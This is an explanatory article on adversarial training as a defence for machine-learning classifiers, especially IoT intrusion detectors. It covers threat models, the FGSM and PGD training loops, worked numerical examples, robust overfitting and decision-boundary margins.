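# Adversarial training as a defence: decision boundaries, clean accuracy and the cost on IoT hardware

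## What adversarial training is and what it defends against

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack program makes small changes to the inputs, chosen to make the current model misclassify them, and the classifier learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers between 2013 and 2017. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists later applications, including malware detection, medical imaging and language models.

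Intrusion detection for the Internet of Things (IoT) is a harder setting. The classifier has to detect attacks in the network traffic of sensors, cameras and industrial controllers. Attackers have a strong incentive to evade it, and the computer running it may have too little memory to store one photograph.

### How a classifier decides, and how it fails

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and assigns it to one of several classes. For an image, the numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. For network traffic, they are features of a connection, such as its duration, protocol and ports. A neural network computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and picks the class with the highest probability.

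Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 90%, and 4.6 when the probability is 1%. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. It can be drawn as a line when there are two features, but with thousands it is a surface that nobody can picture, and it can run very close to an ordinary input without anyone noticing.

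An adversarial example exploits that closeness. It is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, had classified the original correctly. The pattern moved pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified the altered one as a gibbon.

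A "slight" change is harder to define for network traffic than for images. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) describes an attack that alters the features of malicious IoT traffic until a detector classifies it as harmless. On Ton-IoT, a public dataset of such traffic, the attack changed the duration of connections by 0.10 to 1.05 seconds on average, depending on the type of malicious traffic. For distributed denial-of-service floods, in which many machines swamp a target with requests, the change was 0.32 to 1.05 seconds. A large share of the attacks evaded detection after the first step of alteration. Whether a second is a small change depends on how long the connection lasts, and duration is only one of the features involved. The altered traffic must also still carry out its attack, though it doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, as an altered image does.

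### Threat models, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

No classifier withstands unlimited change, since an attacker who may repaint the whole picture can simply paint a gibbon. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model: a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know of the model. The "how much" is the perturbation budget, ε. If δ is the list of changes to the features, two ways of measuring its size dominate the literature:

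- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may alter every feature, but none by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker may spread the change thinly or spend it all in one place.

An ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 budget can each allow changes that the other rules out, so a result for one does not carry over to the other. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A common ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change each value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 0.031 when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by that much moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules out that change but allows a single value to change by half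 the full brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget rules out.

A budget can also be too large for accuracy under attack to be a useful measure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could sort, so the 70% only showed that the test used a weak attack.

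Norms do not suit network traffic well. Ports are categorical and protocol flags are either on or off, so many small numerical changes correspond to no possible packet. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that methods built for continuous data produce infeasible examples when researchers apply them to network traffic without further constraints.

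The remaining part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute which changes raise the loss. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that attacks on it transfer to the original. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, but regards white-box attacks as the proper test of a defence because they show the worst case.

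Black-box attacks can also be strong. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) attacked four very small detectors for industrial IoT traffic with HopSkipJump, which can work from predicted labels alone. Two of the four fell from about 95% accuracy to 6%, while the other two kept roughly half of their accuracy. This was a single run on 100 samples, and the attack altered lists of features rather than live traffic. Its settings limited the number of steps and queries but not the size of the change, so the 6% is better read as a sign of fragility than as a measure of accuracy against changes of a limited size.

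Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues measured both for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255. The table below gives their results for two of the attacks they ran. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD-K) takes K smaller steps of the same kind and stays within the budget throughout.

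| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Attacker's knowledge | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD-7, computed on a separately trained robust copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| PGD-7, computed on a copy with standard training | Black-box | 86.0% |

This one network's robust accuracy is 86% or 46%, depending on the row. The figure means very little unless the attack is stated with it, and a seller could choose to quote the bottom row. With standard training, which uses only unaltered inputs, the same architecture reaches 95.2% clean accuracy, so adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points.

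### Where the method came from

NIST traces adversarial examples for linear classifiers to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed how spammers could get past spam filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep neural networks were also vulnerable and coined the term "adversarial examples". They set the attack up as an optimisation problem: given an image x and a wrong class l, find the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, for which the classifier assigns x + r to l and every pixel stays within its valid range. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, which succeeded on every sample they tried.

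Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, which makes the substitute-model attack possible.

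The same paper contains the first attempt at adversarial training of deep networks, though the aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs rather than to defend against attacks. Mixing adversarial examples into the training of a small digit classifier brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) alone. Generating the examples with L-BFGS was too slow for anyone to develop the method much further.

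Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle, starting from an explanation of why the examples exist. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n features, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n. The budget ε stays fixed while n grows. For a 224 × 224 colour image, n is 150,528; with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the shift is about 10.5, enough to overturn most decisions. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. Neural networks are not linear, but the argument was that they are linear enough, and that a single gradient calculation should therefore find a damaging change:

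δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes little enough compute to run afresh on every training batch, so the adversarial examples keep up with the model as it changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and adversarial examples equal weight in the loss and trained a network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained control networks on inputs with random noise of the same size, the error stayed between 86% and 90%. The improvement therefore came from choosing the worst change, not just from training on changed inputs.

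The weakness was that the network was tested with the same attack used to train it. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network could overfit to FGSM's narrow range of examples and show no robustness to PGD. They recast training as a min-max problem (find the parameters with the lowest loss under the worst change that the budget allows) and used PGD to search for that change. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a network with standard training had 99.2% clean accuracy and 6.4% under FGSM. Their adversarially trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table are from the same work and are much worse. Both sets of results are now dated, but the min-max formulation remains the usual starting point.

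### Attacks it addresses and attacks it does not

Adversarial training defends against evasion, in which the attacker changes an input at the time of use without changing the model. Stronger attacks have broken many proposed defences against evasion, but NIST names adversarial training as one of three kinds that have proved resilient. The other two, randomized smoothing and formal verification, can prove that certain predictions will not change if changes to the input stay within a set limit. Adversarial training provides no such proof, and its resistance has been measured only against the attacks tried so far.

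Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or relabels training data or tampers with the model's parameters. The attacker may also plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen answer. Adversarial training assumes its labels are correct and cannot detect poisoning. It may even spread the damage, since it teaches the model to assign a mislabelled input's wrong class to everything within ε of that input. In IoT systems that use federated learning, where devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server, a hijacked device can also send malicious updates.

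Adversarial training also does not stop model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to queries, though it can soften the consequences. An attacker with a good copy can mount white-box attacks, so the white-box robust accuracy then applies. In the table above, accuracy under the same PGD-7 attack falls from 64.2% to 50.0%.

Some evasion attacks don't fit within any norm budget. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without computing any gradients. A model that resists tiny changes to every pixel may not resist cropping. Detectors can also fail with no attacker involved, when the network changes. When Hakim and colleagues moved their four detectors to a different network, the F1 score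 (a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms) fell from 0.97 to between 0.09 and 0.28. How well a detector coped with the move was unrelated to how well it resisted HopSkipJump.

### The hardware

An edge device is a computer near the source of the data. Edge devices in IoT systems fall roughly into three classes. The figures here are rounded values for common products, and some boards fall outside them.

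| Class | Typical example | Working memory | Power in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microcontroller | Arm Cortex-M chip in a sensor or meter | Tens of kilobytes to about 1 MB | Milliwatts to a few hundred milliwatts |
| Single-board computer or gateway | Raspberry Pi; industrial router | 0.5 to 16 GB | About 2 to 15 W |
| Small GPU board | NVIDIA Jetson | 4 to 64 GB | About 7 to 60 W |

Memory grows by a factor of a thousand or more between the first row and the second, and this gap matters more than the one between the second and the third. A microcontroller often runs on a battery, without a full operating system. It can hold a small trained model. The four detectors that Hakim and colleagues built take up 4.7 to 7.9 KB each, well within the 250 to 500 KB they cite as a common allowance for machine learning on such chips. Training needs much more memory, because it must also store the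 data, the gradients and the intermediate results of every layer. A gateway has enough memory to train small models, and a GPU board can also do the arithmetic at a reasonable speed.

### Training cost and running cost

Adversarial training adds computation almost entirely during training. For every batch, the attack has to compute gradients with respect to the inputs, once for FGSM and K times for PGD-K, before the ordinary weight update. The attack is not used after training, so a device runs the resulting weights exactly as it would run weights from standard training.

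For example, the smallest neural detector in the study by Hakim and colleagues has 16 inputs, layers of 16 and 8 units, and 2 outputs, for a total of 426 parameters and 400 multiplications per decision. Adversarial training would change the values of the parameters but not their number, so memory, speed and energy per decision would stay the same. The server does all the extra work if the operator trains there and ships the finished model, but devices that train on their own data have to do it themselves at every retraining.

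All of this assumes an unchanged architecture, but Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does. Their smallest MNIST networks learned the digits well enough under standard training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Enlarging the network to avoid this adds computation for every input for as long as the device is in service.

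## How to run the training loop

Standard training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the expected value over labelled inputs (x, y), in practice the average over the training set. The maximum is inside the average, so an attack searches for a separate perturbation δ for each input while the weights stay fixed. The inner problem is therefore an ordinary attack on the current model, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the inputs that the attack produced.

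With two classes, cross-entropy is above 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) whenever the model picks the wrong class. An input whose true worst-case loss is below 0.693 therefore has no adversarial example within the budget. But finding the true maximum for a neural network takes an impractical amount of computation. Training instead uses the highest loss its attack finds, and several of the settings below help keep that loss close to the maximum.

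### The PGD loop, line by line

For each batch of inputs x with labels y, training with PGD-K runs as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y).
3. Take a signed step, δ ← δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Project: cut every entry of δ back to the range −ε to ε, then cut x + δ back to the valid range of the data, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.
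5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Update the weights on the altered inputs, θ ← θ − η · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ, y), where η is the learning rate.

The random start changes which part of the budget the attack searches. Each training input appears once per epoch (one full pass through the data) and gets a new start each time, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch.

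The sign in line 3 discards the size of the gradient and moves every feature by the same amount, α. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this is the fastest way to raise a loss that is roughly linear nearby, because moving one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move. An ℓ2 budget needs a different step, α · g/‖g‖₂, and a projection that shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

In line 6, the code should treat δ as a constant and not differentiate back through the K attack steps. FGSM training uses the same loop with a single step of size ε and, in its original form, no random start.

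Batch normalization needs some care during the attack. Its layers rescale a network's intermediate results using running averages of their mean and variance, and in training mode they update those averages at every attack step, on half-finished perturbations. Evaluation mode freezes the averages. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two modes on six network architectures in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks commonly used to test robust accuracy, rose or fell by at most 0.34 points.

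### One update by hand

A logistic classifier with two features is small enough to work through on paper. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it gives class +1 the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For an input with label +1, the loss is −log σ(s). Its gradient is −(1 − σ(s)) · w with respect to the input and −(1 − σ(s)) · x with respect to the weights.

This example uses weights w = (1, 5), input x = (0.5, 0.1), label +1, ε = 0.2 and a learning rate of 1. The clean score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the classifier is right, with a loss of 0.313. The input gradient is about (−0.27, −1.34). Both components are negative, so FGSM subtracts 0.2 from each feature, which gives (0.3, −0.1). The score falls to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier is now wrong, and the loss rises to 0.798.

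The table shows one weight update on the clean input, one on the altered input, and one on an equal mix of the two. The worst-case score is the lowest that any allowed perturbation can produce with the new weights.

| Update computed on | 1 − σ(s) | New weights | Clean score afterwards | Worst-case score afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean input (0.5, 0.1) | 0.269 | (1.134, 5.027) | 1.070 | −0.162 |
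| Altered input (0.3, −0.1) | 0.550 | (1.165, 4.945) | 1.077 | −0.145 |
| Half of each | – | (1.150, 4.986) | 1.073 | −0.154 |

The second feature is only 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can flip its sign, which makes the large weight on it fragile. The attack lowered the score by 1.2, and 1.0 of that came through this feature. Clean training raises the fragile weight further because the feature agrees with the label on the unaltered input, while adversarial training lowers it. The first feature stays positive after the attack, and its weight rises in all three rows.

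It takes four adversarial updates, each with a fresh attack, to bring the worst-case score above zero and make the classifier robust on this input. With clean updates it takes six, and by then the fragile weight has grown to 5.14.

With a linear score, PGD would have found the same altered input as FGSM, given enough steps to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network the signs change as the input moves, and PGD's extra steps let it adjust to those changes.

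### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation works

The weight update takes the gradient with δ held fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, justifies this under certain conditions. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇_θ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

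A very small change in the weights may move the worst perturbation slightly, but the loss is flat around a smooth maximum, so this move does not affect the loss to first order. If the maximum lies at a corner of the budget, as in the worked example, it usually does not move at all.

We can check this directly in the example. The worst-case score of a linear classifier is w · x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its derivative with respect to the weights is x − ε · sign(w), or (0.3, −0.1), which is exactly the FGSM input. The adversarial update in the table is therefore a true gradient step on the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out a weaker form of the theorem for cases where several perturbations tie for the highest loss and the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a logistic classifier. The gradient at any of the tied perturbations is then a subgradient,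 the usual substitute for a gradient at a kink.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Their loss is not convex in the weights, common activation functions have kinks, and PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the highest one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accordingly treats adversarial training as a heuristic that works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues defended it partly by experiment, starting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, though the perturbations themselves lay far apart. It therefore matters little which of these local maxima an attack reaches, but there could still be a perturbation with a much higher loss that PGD does not find.

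In their theoretical argument, they wrongly claimed that a weight step computed at any exact worst perturbation is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises that loss, whatever the learning rate.

A gradient step computed at one worst-case perturbation can raise the maximum loss when another perturbation ties with it. Suppose perturbations A and B have the same, highest loss on some input, and the weight gradient is (1, 0) at A and (−1, 1) at B. A step of −η(1, 0) lowers the loss at A by η but raises it at B by η, so the maximum goes up. A step of η(−1, −2) would have lowered both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this problem, noting that making the model less sensitive to one adversarial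 example need not help with the others.

Latorre and colleagues proposed an algorithm that looks for an update direction that works for the whole set of worst perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster in early training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization. Plain PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalization and the common ReLU activation. The researchers said that current theory could not explain why, so the case for plain PGD training is mainly empirical.

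The weights may not converge even with exact gradients. If the hand-worked updates continue for more than a thousand steps, the fragile weight reaches zero. Once it is slightly negative, the worst change to the second feature switches from −0.2 to +0.2, the altered value becomes 0.3, and the next update pushes the weight back up. It then oscillates around zero by an amount that depends on the learning rate. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a linear classifier. When the attacker and classifier take turns making their best response to each other, the process may never converge, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

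### What a poor inner search does

A weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss, so training can reduce the measured loss by making that particular attack fail, without making the model robust. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. The network correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images and 95.1% of FGSM examples, but 0.0% of PGD-7 examples. Accuracy was still 95.0% when the FGSM test used a random start, so that test did not reveal the failure either.

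Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a warning sign that the network may have learned to recognise the label from the pattern FGSM adds, which is computed using the true label. FGSM is a reasonable attack to train with when the loss is close enough to linear for it to find nearly the same examples as PGD, as is often the case at smaller budgets. Robustness can also collapse suddenly during single-step training, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this collapse to the restricted directions of FGSM's search.

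A milder version of the problem is easy to miss. Pang and colleagues tried ending the PGD search early on inputs that the model already misclassified. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, rose from 82.5% to 86.5%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points under PGD-10, but from 48.5% to 46.6% under the stronger AutoAttack. It therefore makes sense to monitor training with an attack stronger than the one in the loop.

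### Choosing the norm, budget, step size and number of steps

The norm and ε come from the threat model, so they should not be tuned for better accuracy. A smaller ε will nearly always give higher accuracy, but only against smaller changes. When Mądry and colleagues varied ε at test time, robust accuracy at values below the training ε was at least as high as at the training ε itself. Their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon above that value. A sensible ε for training is therefore the largest change that the model has to withstand. For data other than images, using one ε for all features only makes sense if they share a scale, and in network traffic some features cannot change freely.

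The step size α and the number of steps K have to match the perturbation budget ε. K steps can change a feature by at most K × α, while the allowed band is 2ε wide.

| Training set-up | ε | Step size α | K | Furthest travel | Width of the band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
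| CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 20/255 | 16/255 |

With ten steps of 2/255, the search can reach any corner of the budget from any random start, with some distance left over to change direction. With the settings in the other two rows, it can't always cross the band. Steps can also be too large, since a step as wide as the band can only jump from edge to edge. More steps improve the search, but each one requires another gradient calculation, and the loss levels off after a small number of them.

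Ten steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255 is still the usual choice for CIFAR-10. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used these settings with the TRADES loss, which is the clean loss plus a weighted penalty for predictions that change under perturbation. They set ε to 4/255 for ImageNet.

The loop above trains only on altered inputs, but training can also include clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues used an equal mix of the two. In the worked example, an equal mix lowers the fragile weight by 0.014, compared with 0.055 for altered inputs alone.

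### Ordinary settings matter more than usual

Pang and colleagues compared the published settings of more than twenty adversarial training methods and found them highly inconsistent, even in papers that used the same architecture. Some of the differences were large enough to hide or imitate the gain from a new method. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, had the clearest effect. These are their results for a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, with everything else held the same:

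| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Clean accuracy barely changes across the three weight decay values, all of which were in common use. Tuning weight decay on clean data would therefore give no reason to prefer the value in the bottom row.

On a ResNet-18 with a learning rate that dropped in steps, stochastic gradient descent with momentum reached 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Adam reached 44.0%. A batch size of 128 worked well with a learning rate of 0.1. Increasing the batch size to 512 at the same learning rate lowered PGD-10 accuracy by about three points, but raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size recovered nearly all of that accuracy. Increasing ε or the learning rate gradually over the first epochs made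 no real difference.

Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. A small network trained on tabular traffic data will need its own search, which should compare robust accuracy on validation data.

### Robust overfitting

In standard training, running for longer rarely does much harm to test accuracy. In adversarial training it often does. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then declined to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training data kept rising. This pattern is robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found it on four image datasets and under both norms. Their results for ℓ∞ budgets,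 converted here from error rates to accuracies, were:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust test accuracy | Robust test accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Huang and colleagues note that clean accuracy stays stable while robust accuracy declines, so the problem is only visible in a plot of robust accuracy on data that the model does not train on. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves with the same decline and a lower peak. A smaller network would not have solved the problem either. Wider networks had better robust accuracy both at their peak and at the end of training, though it still fell between the two.

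The decline is larger at larger perturbation budgets (ε). *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) plots it for CIFAR-10 at four values of ε, and it is fairly mild at 2/255 but severe at the larger values.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, offer an explanation that fits this. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model got them wrong during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest. After the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise and, at the same time, robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. They conclude that the network was memorising the labels of hard images, many of them unrepresentative or mislabelled, without learning anything that carried over to new images.

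Their theory explains why an attack makes this worse. In the logistic classifier above, the factor 1 − σ(s) scales each input's effect on the weights. Suppose an attack lowers every score by 0.4. For an easy input with a score of 4, the factor rises from 0.018 to 0.027. For a hard input with a score of 0.5, it rises from 0.38 to 0.48, an increase about eleven times as large. Larger budgets widen the difference, so the weight updates depend increasingly on inputs the model can only memorise. The proof covers a linear model, but the measurements on real networks showed the same trend.

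### Remedies for robust overfitting

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them with PGD during training, and kept the checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) with the best robust accuracy on those images. For a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for a checkpoint chosen using the test set itself. With 1,000 images the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are not meaningful, but the method can easily detect a fall of eight points.

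Early stopping also explained some apparent earlier progress. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, far above plain PGD training, but its training had been stopped early. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the original TRADES figure. They also tried stronger penalties on the weights, masking out patches of training images, and blending pairs of images, but none of these alone did better than early stopping.

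Weight averaging smooths out the last part of training. One method is to update a running average of the weights after every training step, θ̄ ← 0.999 θ̄ + 0.001 θ, and deploy θ̄ at the end. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, this averages over roughly the last two and a half epochs. Another method is to average checkpoints from late in the run. Either way, the device runs one ordinary set of weights, so the only overhead is memory for a second copy during training.

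The average should normally not be used in the training updates. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that constantly pulling the weights towards it, at moderate strength, destroyed single-step training because the pull also undid useful learning. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes these two remedies as partial and still counts robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training.

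Lee and colleagues found that removing hard examples from training once the model had mostly converged raised robust test accuracy. The gain was larger than the gain in clean accuracy from the same step in standard training. Because the right number to remove isn't known in advance, they propose softening the labels instead. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the true class with a lower one, such as 90%, and shares the rest among the other classes. Their version smooths more for harder examples, which leaves the model less to memorise. Pang and colleagues had found that smoothing all labels equally raised accuracy under AutoAttack slightly, from 48.5% to 49.2% at the best setting. They also cautioned that smoothing can hide gradients from an attack, so a model trained this way needs especially careful testing.

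Adding more data was the only change that clearly improved on early stopping alone. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images whose labels came from a standard classifier, and reached 59.8% robust accuracy with early stopping. Without early stopping, the final robust accuracy averaged 52.9% and varied by several points from epoch to epoch, so it was still necessary to choose a checkpoint by its validation accuracy.

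Since then, synthetic images have largely replaced collected ones. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, is trained on the original training set and then produces new labelled examples. The classifier trains on both the real and synthetic images, with the same PGD attack. Huang and colleagues call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their CIFAR-10 runs used 1 million, 20 million or 50 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 real ones. They improved clean and robust accuracy further by adding a loss term that brings the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image closer to the diffusion model's representation of the same image. The diffusion model is not part of the finished classifier, so it adds no computation when the classifier runs.

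## How training on perturbed inputs moves the decision boundary

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary, in the norm of the threat model. If the classifier labels an input correctly and the margin is larger than ε, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the label. True robust accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs that are classified correctly with a margin larger than ε. The training loop does not compute margins, but every weight update changes them, and for a linear classifier we can derive the change with simple algebra.

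### The linear case

Suppose a classifier picks class +1 when the score w·x + b is positive, and class −1 otherwise. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the input reaches the boundary when that fall equals the score. This gives

margin = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For an ℓ2 budget the denominator is √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) instead.

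For the input x = (0.5, 0.1) from the hand-worked update, with b = 0, the weights (1, 5) give a score of 1.0 and a margin of 1.0/6, or 0.167. The weights (1, 0) give a lower score of 0.5 but a larger margin of 0.5/1, or 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can fool the first classifier but not the second, even though the second is less confident on the clean input.

Adversarial training prefers the second classifier because of what the attack does to the loss. With the label y written as +1 or −1, the worst-case loss is

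log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)]))

This is the ordinary logistic loss with ε times the sum of the absolute weights subtracted from the score. It resembles the usual penalty on absolute weights, but the subtraction happens inside the loss, so it hardly changes the loss on inputs that are already far on the correct side of the boundary. An ordinary penalty pushes the weights toward zero throughout training.

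The formula also shows which features lose their weight. For an input of class +1, a positive weight wᵢ adds wᵢ(xᵢ − ε) to the worst-case score. With ε = 0.2, each unit of weight on the first feature adds 0.3, while each unit of weight on the second subtracts 0.1.

The boundary here is the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0. With weights (1, 5), it is nearly parallel to the first feature's axis, so a small change in the second feature can move the input across it. The table continues the hand-worked updates on this one input, with a learning rate of 1 and a new attack for each update.

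| Updates | Weights after adversarial updates | Angle between the boundary and the first feature's axis | Margin | Margin after as many clean updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 5) | 11° | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | (1.6, 4.8) | 19° | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 24 | (4.0, 4.0) | 45° | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| About 1,250 | (16, 0) | 90° | 0.50 | 0.34 |

When the boundary is at 90°, no change to the second feature can move an input across it. Clean updates also turn the boundary, though more slowly, because the first feature is larger on this input. They move the weights towards a ratio of 5 to 1, which would give a margin of 0.43. On other inputs the second feature may be the only useful one, and a classifier that no longer uses it will get those inputs wrong. This is one source of the lost clean accuracy.

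### From a line to a network

A neural network has one score per class. Let g(x) be the gap between the true class's score and the highest of the others. The boundary is where g is zero, and near x the linear formula still holds approximately:

margin ≈ g(x) / (the sum of |∂g/∂xᵢ| over all features)

Training can widen the margin by increasing the gap or by reducing the slope of g. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the margin, because the gap and the slope grow by the same factor.

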